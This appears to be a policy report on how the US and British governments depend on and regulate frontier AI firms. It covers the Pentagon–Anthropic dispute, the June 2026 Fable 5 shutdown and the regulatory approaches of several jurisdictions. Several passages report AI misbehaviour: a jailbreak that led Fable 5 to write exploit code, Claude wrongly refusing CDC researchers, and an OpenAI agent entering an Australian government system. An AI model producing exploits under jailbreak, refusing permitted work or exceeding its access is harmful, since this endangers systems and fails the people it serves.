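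The longest estimate in the report came from Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security. He said that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months, two to three times as long as the order allowed. But he was describing the replacement of a whole system, and the people Reuters spoke to liked Claude and had work invested in it, so they had some reason to make the move sound hard. If the Pentagon's June count is right, most replacements were probably quicker.

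Finding other suppliers was much easier. Elon Musk's xAI had signed a contract for classified work before the February deadline. OpenAI announced its own deal hours after the government broke with Anthropic, and by May the Pentagon had classified agreements with eight firms, including Google. A senior official had conceded to Axios that the other developers were "just behind" in specialised government uses. A contractor told Reuters that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query.

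So the military gave up a modest amount of quality each year by switching models (v in the earlier formula) but faced a large one-off switching cost (S), made up of certification, rebuilt software and retraining. Much of that cost came from the government's own rules rather than from Anthropic. The Pentagon could have done that work without time pressure by certifying a second model before it needed one. Michael drew the same lesson and told a podcast that he wanted every developer on "the same exact terms because I need redundancy". In May he promised that "never again will we be single-threaded with any one model", according to Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*.

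That plan works for a model with close rivals, but the government made an exception for Mythos, which no rival could match. Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April and offered to share it for defensive cybersecurity. Ten days later, Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together on it. The California judgment cites news reports from around that time that the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying it. The National Security Agency is part of the Defense Department, so part of the Pentagon was reportedly adopting a new Anthropic model while the rest was under orders to remove the old ones.

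### What each side claimed

The government's argument was about who decides how a country fights. Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people would determine the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Officials also made a practical complaint to Axios, that the two exceptions left large grey areas and the military couldn't negotiate individual uses with a company or risk Claude blocking one unexpectedly. Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to phone them in real time for permission to go beyond a limit. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, conceded in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but argued that a supplier whose product is critical to a mission shouldn't reserve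 control over lawful military uses of it.

Amodei accepted much of this. He wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He had also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. But he argued that a developer knows where its model fails and may decline to sell it for a job it can't do safely. This argument is stronger for autonomous weapons, where Anthropic's case rested on its own testing, than for surveillance, where Amodei was objecting to what the law allows. On surveillance, a critic could fairly ask why a company should correct Congress.

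The two sides disagree mainly about whether refusing to sell something for a certain use amounts to a veto. It doesn't if several suppliers are ready, because the government can buy from another one. With only one model on the classified networks, a refusal works like a veto until a replacement is ready. The Pentagon's dependence therefore made Hegseth's charge that Anthropic wanted to "seize veto power" more plausible, and the charge became weaker with each rival model the department certified. Hegseth also overlooked that the limits had been in the contract for two years, while the military praised Claude and relied on it more and more. The Pentagon then reopened the terms to ask for more. Anthropic had asked for nothing new, so it wasn't exploiting its customer's dependence in the way one would fear from a supplier.

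### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because Congress had sent challenges under the two laws to different courts. Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused on 8 April to suspend the FASCSA designation while it considered the case. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military purchases in wartime.

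Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every issue on 27 August. The 2010 statute concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Lin read this as aimed at covert acts, and Anthropic had stated its limits openly. She also found that the Pentagon had skipped required steps. Its rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael had written this one while he was negotiating the contract. The Pentagon should also have explained to Congress why milder measures wouldn't work, but it didn't do so in the letters.

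The government's technical case had also failed. In his memorandum, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that it can't access a model once the military has installed it, and that each update is a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. In court the government argued instead that a future version might contain hidden flaws, a risk with any developer's model. The only remaining objection specific to Anthropic was distrust, which Lin traced to the company's public criticism. Michael had complained in his memorandum of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin held that the government had retaliated against protected speech and had denied the company a hearing. She also asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president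 would be unconstitutional, and he wouldn't say yes or no.

The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on 25 September, by two votes to one. FASCSA covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function "or otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that a person can manipulate a product without any bad motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) quotes him as writing that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon can't keep using systems "trapped in amber", so the majority treated the military's need for a steady supply of new models as part of the danger. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority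 Under FASCSA* (2026) notes that the judges cited Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at one agency as evidence that it might fail the military. The agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic later fixed the problem.

| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 (2010) | FASCSA (2018) |
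| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Bad motive | Required | Not required |
| Why the Pentagon acted | Mainly to punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| No hearing beforehand | Unconstitutional, since nothing was urgent | Acceptable, since the matter was urgent |
| Outcome | Court set the designation aside | Designation stands |

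The rulings are compatible on the statutes, and the D.C. Circuit wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older law, but they conflict on motive. This may be partly because Lin was also judging the president's order and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, which the government's lawyers conceded had no basis in law. A contract dispute can explain why the Pentagon dropped Anthropic, especially since the Pentagon welcomed firms that accepted the term, but it can't easily explain why the federal housing regulator had to drop Anthropic too.

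Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" took its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage", and so required deceit. She wrote that the law was never meant to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government dislikes.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), says such requests are usually unlikely to succeed but thinks the dissent and the conflict with the California case improve the odds. On 18 November, the government urged the court to deny the request, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance, Foretek (2026) reported. The court had not ruled by then.

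Only the designation covering the Pentagon's supply chain is still in effect, and civilian agencies can buy Claude again. Even the Pentagon's ban was incomplete in mid-October. According to Steptoe, the department hadn't posted the formal exclusion order in the government's contractor database that it needs to apply the ban widely.

### Bargaining power, judgement and willingness to regulate

Dependence did not stop the government from acting against Anthropic. It dropped its best supplier of classified AI at the start of a war, though its own staff thought this wasteful, and got the terms it wanted from every other supplier. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a state can't risk confronting a firm it needs. According to Michael, dependence even pushed the Pentagon towards a confrontation, because its leaders were alarmed at how much they relied on one company.

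But dependence did affect how the government phased out Claude. The ban came with a six-month delay for the users who relied on Claude most. Trump threatened Anthropic with criminal consequences if it didn't help during the phase-out, which suggests the government still needed its product. Michael was still trying to close a deal the day after the designation, and the National Security Agency got its exception. A supplier more willing to use the government's dependence might have gained more from it.

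Anthropic didn't give way either. Losing the Pentagon agreement was not a great threat to a company of its size, but the wider measures were. If they stayed in force, Anthropic expected to lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients. More than a hundred corporate customers had also contacted it in alarm. Lin's injunction came within a month, and nobody knows whether the company could have held out for a year without it.

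The Pentagon had its own means of judging Claude. It tests each new version on prompts that resemble real missions, and Anthropic only answers questions and responds to feedback. This is better than relying on a developer's word, and it counts against the fear that a dependent government sees only what its supplier shows it. Yet officials made little use of this testing in making the designation. Michael didn't explain in his memorandum why the testing would miss a hidden flaw, and the Pentagon's audit of its existing Anthropic software had produced no evidence of tampering that the government was willing to put before the court. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also records no attempt to check Amodei's claim that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons. The officials were angry with their supplier rather than captured by it, and anger can also distort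 technical judgement.

The dispute is weaker evidence of the government's willingness to regulate than it may seem. The strongest measures the government took against any AI supplier in those months were meant to remove limits on a model's use. That doesn't show that it would accept the same drawbacks to impose a safety rule, which would tend to make the product less useful to the department facing them. The Pentagon fought its supplier to keep an important tool fully usable, much as Braun's central bankers were strict with banks where their own work required it.

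Another explanation is that this administration simply disliked such limits. In his January memorandum, Hegseth mocked "Utopian Idealism" in AI policy, and Trump called Anthropic a radical left company. A government with those views might have been just as hostile to safeguards if it had bought no military AI, but it would have had no contract in which to forbid them. The dispute therefore weakens the broad claim that dependent states can't act against suppliers, but leaves open the narrower claim that they are reluctant to impose safety rules. The June order that restricted Anthropic's newest models is a closer test of the narrower claim.

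### What other suppliers can learn

Other developers can see that a firm that refuses the Pentagon's demands can lose much more business than the contract itself. One Anthropic partner with a contract worth millions a year switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with war. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment. In October, 17 former national-security officials, including former director of national intelligence Avril Haines, asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider. In a brief reported by MeriTalk, they argued that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" can bring a designation. Henderson argued that whichever firm replaced Anthropic would likewise have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk being named a national-security threat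 itself.

The D.C. Circuit's reasoning makes this worse for developers, because they all shape their models' behaviour in training and release new versions, so they can all "manipulate" their products as the majority uses the word. Which firm the Pentagon designates then depends largely on which one it falls out with. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether the same logic would apply to a logistics contractor that won't send its staff into a war zone without protection, or a cloud company that threatens to cut off service over unpaid bills.

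Michael's wish for equal terms adds to the pressure. Having several interchangeable suppliers would keep the military from depending on any one of them and strengthen its bargaining power. But if all of them must accept any lawful use, none can offer a stricter contract, and the only safeguards on military AI would be the law and whatever the Pentagon chooses to add. Google, OpenAI and xAI had agreed to lift their ordinary guardrails for the military's unclassified work before the February ultimatum. OpenAI's classified deal reportedly included a "safety layer". Amodei called it "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, though as a competitor he had an obvious interest in criticizing it.

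A large firm could also find the dispute encouraging. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, sued, won in one court and lost in another, and ended the year with far more revenue than it started with. It could do this because nearly all its revenue came from other customers. A start-up that had built its business around military contracts would probably have signed.

The Pentagon used this power to remove limits, but a later administration could use it to require safeguards. It could write them into its AI contracts and exclude under FASCSA any developer that refused them. On the majority's reading, the developer's good intentions wouldn't help it. The safeguards would apply only to what the government itself buys.

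## The June 2026 shutdown of Anthropic's newest models, and Britain's position

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreigners from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because a model's safeguards seemed too weak. Three months earlier, the Pentagon had barred the company for limiting Claude too tightly. Anthropic switched both new models off for everyone, and the department lifted the order 18 days later. This safety measure targeted a firm whose models the US government itself used, and it also cut off allied governments, including Britain's, that had no part in the decision.

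### Why Anthropic switched the models off

Anthropic had released the models three days earlier. Both run on the same underlying system. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look dangerous, especially those for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that would use it to find and fix software flaws.

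The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive applied to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans too.

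The order's legal basis was new. The department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence to provide either model to any foreign person. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the US government had not generally treated a foreigner's remote use of American software as an export. Export specialists told Reuters that the order was therefore legally shaky, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Anthropic complied while it negotiated, and the department withdrew the order before the legal question was settled.

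The government gave national security as its reason, and the trigger was a reported jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to find flaws in software, and in one case it wrote code that showed how to exploit a flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told senior officials. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company then gave the same tasks to eight other models, including the freely available Kimi K2.7, and all eight could write the same code. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity leaders also argued in an open letter that Anthropic's models were only a small advance on their rivals. Tech Policy Press mentions another possible motive, citing a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. The government did not publish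 its own letter, so outsiders could not tell which concern mattered most.

Officials may have wanted the wider shutdown. According to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*, they meant to make Anthropic withdraw the models altogether while they assessed them. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, so the department had no ordinary power to recall a model. A Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) commentary argues that this leaves the government with "ad hoc legal contortions". Anthropic similarly said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process that Congress had set in law.

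### How the order ended

Anthropic's executives met Commerce officials in Washington on Monday 15 June but won no concessions. On 26 June the department let the company restore access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

Anthropic had made concessions by then. It worked with the government to train a new classifier, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though the classifier also makes Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic also promised to give officials early access to its most capable models, assign staff to help them run tests, supply computing power for government research and report serious jailbreaks quickly. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing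 the model's return* presents the reversal as a result of such commitments. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that the government had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

Customers who lost access complained. The security leaders wanted the order lifted, Britain asked for an exemption, and the French president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that might be switched off overnight. It is hard to show that any of this hastened the reversal. Lutnick and Anthropic both attributed it to their work together on safeguards, and the first organisations to regain access were American ones that Washington had approved. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, argues that European and Asian customers are now looking for more reliable suppliers. That might make Washington more careful next time, but it is an effect of the order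 and does little to explain why the order ended.

OpenAI faced milder restrictions. The Treasury, the Commerce Department and two White House offices asked it to limit its new GPT-5.6 models over concerns about hacking and leaks to adversaries, according to Information Matters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #3*. From 26 June, only about twenty partners approved by the government could use them. Commerce cleared a general release on 8 July after further tests, and the models came out the next day, according to Information Matters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #4* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model".

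No order compelled OpenAI to agree, but it had just watched the Commerce Department pull a competitor's product in an afternoon. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days with a powerful model before releasing it to others. Officials had reportedly planned 90 days and shortened the period after lobbying, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). So the industry softened the general rule, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could resist a demand about one model.

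### Who bore the cost

Chatham House noted that the US government took this step while Anthropic's engineers were reportedly helping the National Security Agency use Mythos in operations against adversaries. The government acted despite the risk to its own supply, as it had in the Pentagon dispute.

The order also supports the distinction between losing a government as a customer and losing a market. Anthropic did not give in when the Pentagon threatened to stop buying from it, but it obeyed the Commerce Department's order the same day. Bove attributes this partly to a heavy reliance on federal contracts, but Anthropic's revenue figures do not support that. His better explanation is that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would worry about a company whose products the government could turn off.

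But the government put hardly any of the burden on itself. The order was aimed at foreigners, and American agencies lost Mythos only because Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones. The agencies were among the first to get it back. The new classifier applies to Fable 5, the public model, while approved agencies use Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards. On 5 June, a week before the order, a national security directive had also required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. The administration wanted the public's version to refuse more and its own to refuse less. There is a sensible case for this, since a tool for breaking into networks is useful to a spy agency and dangerous in public hands. Still, it fits the prediction that a dependent government will exempt its own use.

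The source of the government's information is more troubling. Officials acted on a report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, sells its models and develops its own. Government testers had examined Fable's safeguards before release. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation thought both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic's account is fair, the department relied on another supplier's report to recall a product that its own specialists rated highly.

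Politics may also have played a part. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that measures against AI risk can serve as political leverage over companies, and this administration had been quarrelling with Anthropic since February. The limit on GPT-5.6 suggests that the security concern was real, because OpenAI was on much better terms with the government. It doesn't explain why OpenAI received a request and Anthropic an order, though the reason may be that OpenAI had yet to release its models, while Anthropic had already refused to withdraw one.

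### Britain asks for an exemption

Britain has no frontier developer of its own, since London-based Google DeepMind belongs to Google. After the shutdown, Prime Minister Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend asking the White House to restore British access. A source close to Trump told The Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of a special exemption. Officials indicated that any relaxation would more likely apply to everyone, and British users did get Fable 5 back on the same day as the rest of the world.

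The immediate damage was probably small. The Next Web reported that hospitals, financial firms and government researchers had built Fable 5 into their work and lost it without warning. But the model had been on sale for three days, and Anthropic's older models kept running, so organisations could go back to what they had used the week before. In the earlier formula, the switching cost was close to zero, and Britain lost only the new model's improvements.

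The loss would be greater if a cut-off lasted for months, or covered models that people had used for years. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said the ban mattered for defence because drones, counter-drone systems and cybersecurity now use the most capable models. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found the episode somewhat encouraging, according to Fakti's *UK Urgently Assesses Economic Impact of Potential Loss of Access*. Anthropic couldn't exclude foreigners without excluding Americans, so the ban hurt Washington too. That protection may not last, because the partial release of 26 June and the GPT-5.6 preview were both limited to lists of approved organisations, and such a list can leave out a whole country while keeping access for the Americans on it.

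In its 7 July report, *Science diplomacy*, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee cited the limits on Anthropic and OpenAI as evidence that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies", according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* (2026). The committee mainly criticised the government's idea of sovereignty as leverage, under which Britain need not own every part of a technology if it controls some part that others need. Baroness Lloyd of Effra had defended this approach in the House of Lords in June, saying Britain would offer technologies "that no one else can do without". Chi Onwurah, the committee's chair, replied in effect that leverage might not be enough, and that without a realistic plan Britain risked losing access "at the whim of its partners" (Computer Weekly, *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty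 ambition*). The June shutdown supports her argument, since Britain did not get an exemption despite whatever it had to offer.

In August the Cabinet Office asked the business department to work out urgently what Britain would lose if the United States blocked access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Lumenova AI's *A Preview of Everyone's Problem* (2026), which draws on a Financial Times report. Officials wanted an estimate of the economic damage and the risk to cybersecurity, and expected to finish within weeks. The government does not appear to have published the result. One official told the newspaper that losing new models "even for a few weeks" would hurt the economy, though that sounds more like the reason for the study than a finding.

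Ministers were also paying for alternatives, including a £500 million Sovereign AI Fund for British developers and a £1.1 billion hardware plan. More than a third of the companies that the fund backs are American-owned, according to disclosures obtained by the campaign group The New Contract, and the government attached no conditions to stop the others from moving abroad or selling to American firms. Information Matters, which relayed the claim, advised caution until someone independent had examined the documents. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and could still deny it in a crisis, so Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite being allied with the United States. But a country that wanted its own frontier model would have to keep paying for new ones, while Europe only had to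 build Galileo once.

### What Britain and the AI firms promised each other

In 2025 the British government signed memorandums of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. None is legally binding.

| Company and date | What the company offered | What the government offered |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2025 | Its experience of using AI safely, data on how people use AI at work, cooperation with the AI Security Institute | To explore using Claude in public services |
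| OpenAI, July 2025 | Technical information for the institute, a larger London office, possible investment in British data centres | To look for uses of its models in justice, defence, security and education |
| Google DeepMind, December 2025 | An automated materials laboratory in Britain, priority access to its scientific models for British researchers, joint safety research with the institute | To explore using its models in education and other public services |

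The companies hoped to gain a large customer, and the government hoped for investment, expertise and a closer view of the technology. None of the three documents commits Britain to lighter regulation, but they make the same ministers responsible for both bringing the firms in and deciding what rules they should face.

The agreements gave Britain little to enforce. OpenAI pulled out of Stargate UK, a data-centre project in north-east England, in April 2026. About £20 billion of its advertised £30 billion had only been "potential" investment, according to a Guardian investigation that Information Matters summarised. A promise from Anthropic could not have kept Fable 5 running in Britain against an American order either.

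### The AI Security Institute's access to models

The AI Security Institute is Britain's best answer to the fear that a dependent government must take a developer's word. The government set it up in 2023 to test frontier models for dangerous abilities. Its budget is about eight times the roughly $10 million a year that its American counterpart receives, according to AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). It helped test Fable's safeguards before the June release, so British officials had direct knowledge of the model before Washington withdrew it.

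The institute can't compel a developer to hand over a model, so it relies on companies to give it access voluntarily. In September 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until American authorities judged them secure, so the companies also needed Washington's permission to give access. Anthropic did not share the latest version of Mythos with the institute and did not explain why, according to a later Bloomberg report published by NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

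The White House backed down in October after Narayan lobbied it, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Britain had not got what it asked for in June, but this request was smaller. It covered at most a few dozen testers rather than a whole country's customers, and the tests are also useful to American companies. Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III for helping to bring ministers and executives together. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be clear-eyed about how permanent any outcome was.

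A British law might not have prevented the September episode. If Parliament required developers to let the institute test every model before release, and Washington told them not to, an American company would almost certainly obey Washington. Britain could then fine the company or ban the model, but a ban would cut off British users, which is what they had feared the Americans would do. A law would help more when the developer itself is unwilling to allow a test, because it would then have to choose between allowing one and losing the British market.

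### The bill that hasn't come

Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. In the July 2024 King's Speech, which sets out planned laws, the new government said it would seek "appropriate legislation" for this purpose. That November Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the law would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and give the institute independence from ministers.

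The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to stay in line with the new Trump administration, and in June 2025 that they would wait at least another year and write a broader bill that also covered copyright. A government update on AI published on 7 September 2026 listed no bill on frontier models. A week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law. The government responded on 20 November by stressing the role of existing specialist regulators.

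Ministers have given two main reasons for waiting. Narayan told an audience at Labour's 2026 conference that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than people. He said the country lacked the power and data centres to build one, and copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there, so he wouldn't "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that lawyers disagreed. John Buyers of the law firm CMS said the minister was overstating English law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material in Britain risks a civil lawsuit, which is different from a ban. Even if Narayan were right, his argument would cover only models built in Britain. The models the British government and public use come from abroad, and in the leading British case, the photo agency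 Getty Images dropped its claim over training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the country.

Andy Burnham, who succeeded Starmer over the summer, gave the Commons Liaison Committee a different reason on 30 November. He wanted countries to agree common principles first and then legislate at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he hopes its members will sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety that November. He accepted that safeguards might have to begin sooner. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists what he wants countries to agree, including effective human control, openness about risks and incidents, and checks by independent experts. In the meantime he has asked the companies to be transparent and to work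 with the institute, so the testing that Kyle planned in 2024 to make binding is still voluntary.

Common rules would help because a developer is less likely to avoid a market if every large market has the same requirements. But the plan depends on the United States, and Trump has written that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Britain may wait a long time if it legislates only after Washington agrees.

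Critics and analysts suggest other explanations, which are hard to separate:

- Growth policy. The government wanted American investment, and had celebrated a technology deal with the United States that promised £150 billion. Strict rules might have put that at risk. This would be Lindblom's structural power. The deal is now reportedly on ice, yet ministers have not returned to the bill.
- American pressure. Trump has issued an executive order against what he calls "overseas extortion" of American technology companies. Pressure of this kind was also behind demands on taxes and online safety, where Britain held firm.
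- Alignment with Washington. The Guardian's reporting from 2025 supports this most directly, although it rested on unnamed Labour sources.
- Dependence on the models. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, makes the case that a country without its own developer needs new models quickly and can't afford to put companies off.

The timing counts against dependence as the main cause of the bill's delay. Ministers first delayed it in late 2024 and early 2025, before they had signed any of the three agreements and more than a year before the June shutdown. Fear of a cut-off may well have made them more cautious since then. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that firms delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain relative to the United States, and 11 percent in the European Union. She blames regulation. Britain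 had no AI act, however, so other rules or the companies' own launch plans must account for its 7 percent. The EU figure is only four points higher, which suggests that a similar British law would reduce access less than ministers might fear, if the EU's AI Act explains the gap.

### Rules Britain did impose on American firms

Britain has been willing to tax and regulate American technology companies in general. Since 2020 it has charged a digital services tax of 2 percent on the British revenue of large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces, most of which are American. It kept the tax despite pressure from Washington. In June 2026, the month of the shutdown, it banned under-16s from social media, going further than Australia. The US Embassy warned that the rules would burden American firms, according to Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech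 policy* (2026).

Google is the most telling example because it pays the tax and is also an important supplier to the state. The Ministry of Defence has a £400 million agreement with its cloud business, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's reliance on US cloud giants alarms its politicians* (2026). So a British government can tax a company that it relies on. But neither the tax nor the ban on teenagers' accounts affects the services that the state buys, and Google would lose far more by giving up British advertising than it pays in tax. A rule that delayed new AI models would affect the government's own work, and Britain has put off this kind of rule.

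That may be changing. In October 2026 the government proposed a late addition to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let ministers inspect AI developers anywhere in the world, test their models or order them to run tests, and impose sanctions on those that refused. Smith, who objects that Parliament had almost no time to examine the clause, explains that it could cover a developer as a critical supplier when, for example, an energy company or a data centre uses its model. Britain's reliance on a foreign model would then become the legal ground for regulating it. The powers are broad, but they concern cyber security, and Burnham told MPs in November that the bill doesn't fully address the wider problems of AI.

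## How governments regulated the same suppliers in 2025 and 2026

The US federal government probably relies on frontier models more than any other government, and at the start of December 2026 it still had no binding safety law for the companies that develop them. Three US states and the European Union had such laws, although they buy from the same companies. Australia had decided a year earlier not to write one, and an OpenAI agent later got into an Australian government computer system.

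| | Government work on the models | Binding safety rules for developers | Enforcement | Support and opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal government | Targeting, intelligence, cyber operations, office work | None. A pre-release review and an industry accord are both voluntary | The June order against Anthropic, lifted after 18 days; a trade commission inquiry | Anthropic wants mandatory tests. The White House and Meta's chief executive oppose a national regulator |
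| California, New York, Illinois | Office work, some social services | Published safety plans and incident reports (New York from January 2027); independent audits in Illinois soon | A watchdog has accused OpenAI of a breach, which it denies | Anthropic endorsed California's first law. The White House wants federal law to override the states |
| European Union | Military planning through NATO's Maven, office work | Model evaluations, security measures and incident reports | Requests for information; fines possible since August 2026 | Most developers signed a code of practice. Meta refused, and American politicians object |
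| Australia | Mostly office work | None specific to frontier models | No special powers to use | Ministers dropped a plan for mandatory guardrails in December 2025 |

The federal government uses the models heavily and has no binding rules, as one would expect if dependence weakens regulation, but the other places don't fit this pattern. Australia uses the models lightly and has no binding rules either, while the EU has the strictest rules even though European governments use the models for military planning through NATO. These comparisons are rough because no common measure of government use exists.

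### The August review

The June executive order set up the voluntary review of new models but gave officials no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). The White House explained the details to companies at a closed meeting on 4 August. The review covers only closed American models that are among the best at hacking, according to Ramkumar's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (2026). It probably applies to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but might not apply to those from SpaceX and Meta.

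Open-weight models are exempt from the American tests, including Chinese ones, as The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reported. The exemption is odd on safety grounds, because a developer can recall a closed model but not one that thousands of people have already downloaded. The practical reasons for it are that a Chinese developer would hardly accept a voluntary invitation to American tests, and that testing only American open models would have put those models at a disadvantage. The government also wants American open models to succeed, partly so that it can rely less on closed ones. Its wish to depend less on the suppliers of closed models may therefore have led it to go easier on developers of open ones.

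The review's burden falls mainly on major suppliers. If Washington went easiest on the companies it needed most, the review would have spared OpenAI and Google and covered Meta. The review is voluntary, but executives told Ramkumar that skipping it would be risky, particularly if a safety problem came up afterwards. The June shutdown makes their concern understandable.

The White House had not published its AI framework by September, when advocacy groups asked for it in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). They argued that Congress needed the document to write its own rules. While the terms are secret, outsiders can't tell whether officials treat one supplier more gently than another. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, wants the framework to stay flexible. He said a regulatory regime would "strangle growth" and be out of date within 48 hours.

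### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump signed an accord on AI safety with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. At least five of the six sell to the federal government. The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities through internal controls, work with outside auditors and have an independent committee supervise the teams responsible. The accord has no legal force, but Trump called it "morally binding", according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

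Officials met the six companies on 3 December to agree dates. They are to hire external auditors by the end of the year and set minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and they aim to have a board committee review compliance by that day, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These are real steps, but the companies choose and pay the auditors, and nobody can fine a company that misses a date.

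Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the federal AI task force that Trump created in October to coordinate the government's efforts to keep America ahead in superintelligence. The intelligence agencies Clayton oversees use the suppliers' models in their daily work, so a large customer is leading the government's talks with those suppliers about safety. A civilian regulator would have less reason to worry about an interruption in service.

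Trump might well have opposed binding rules anyway. Two days before the signing, he summed up his view of AI as "Let's go and let's win" (Constantin, 2026), and he had dinner with Amodei a few hours later.

### An inquiry, and the fight over state laws

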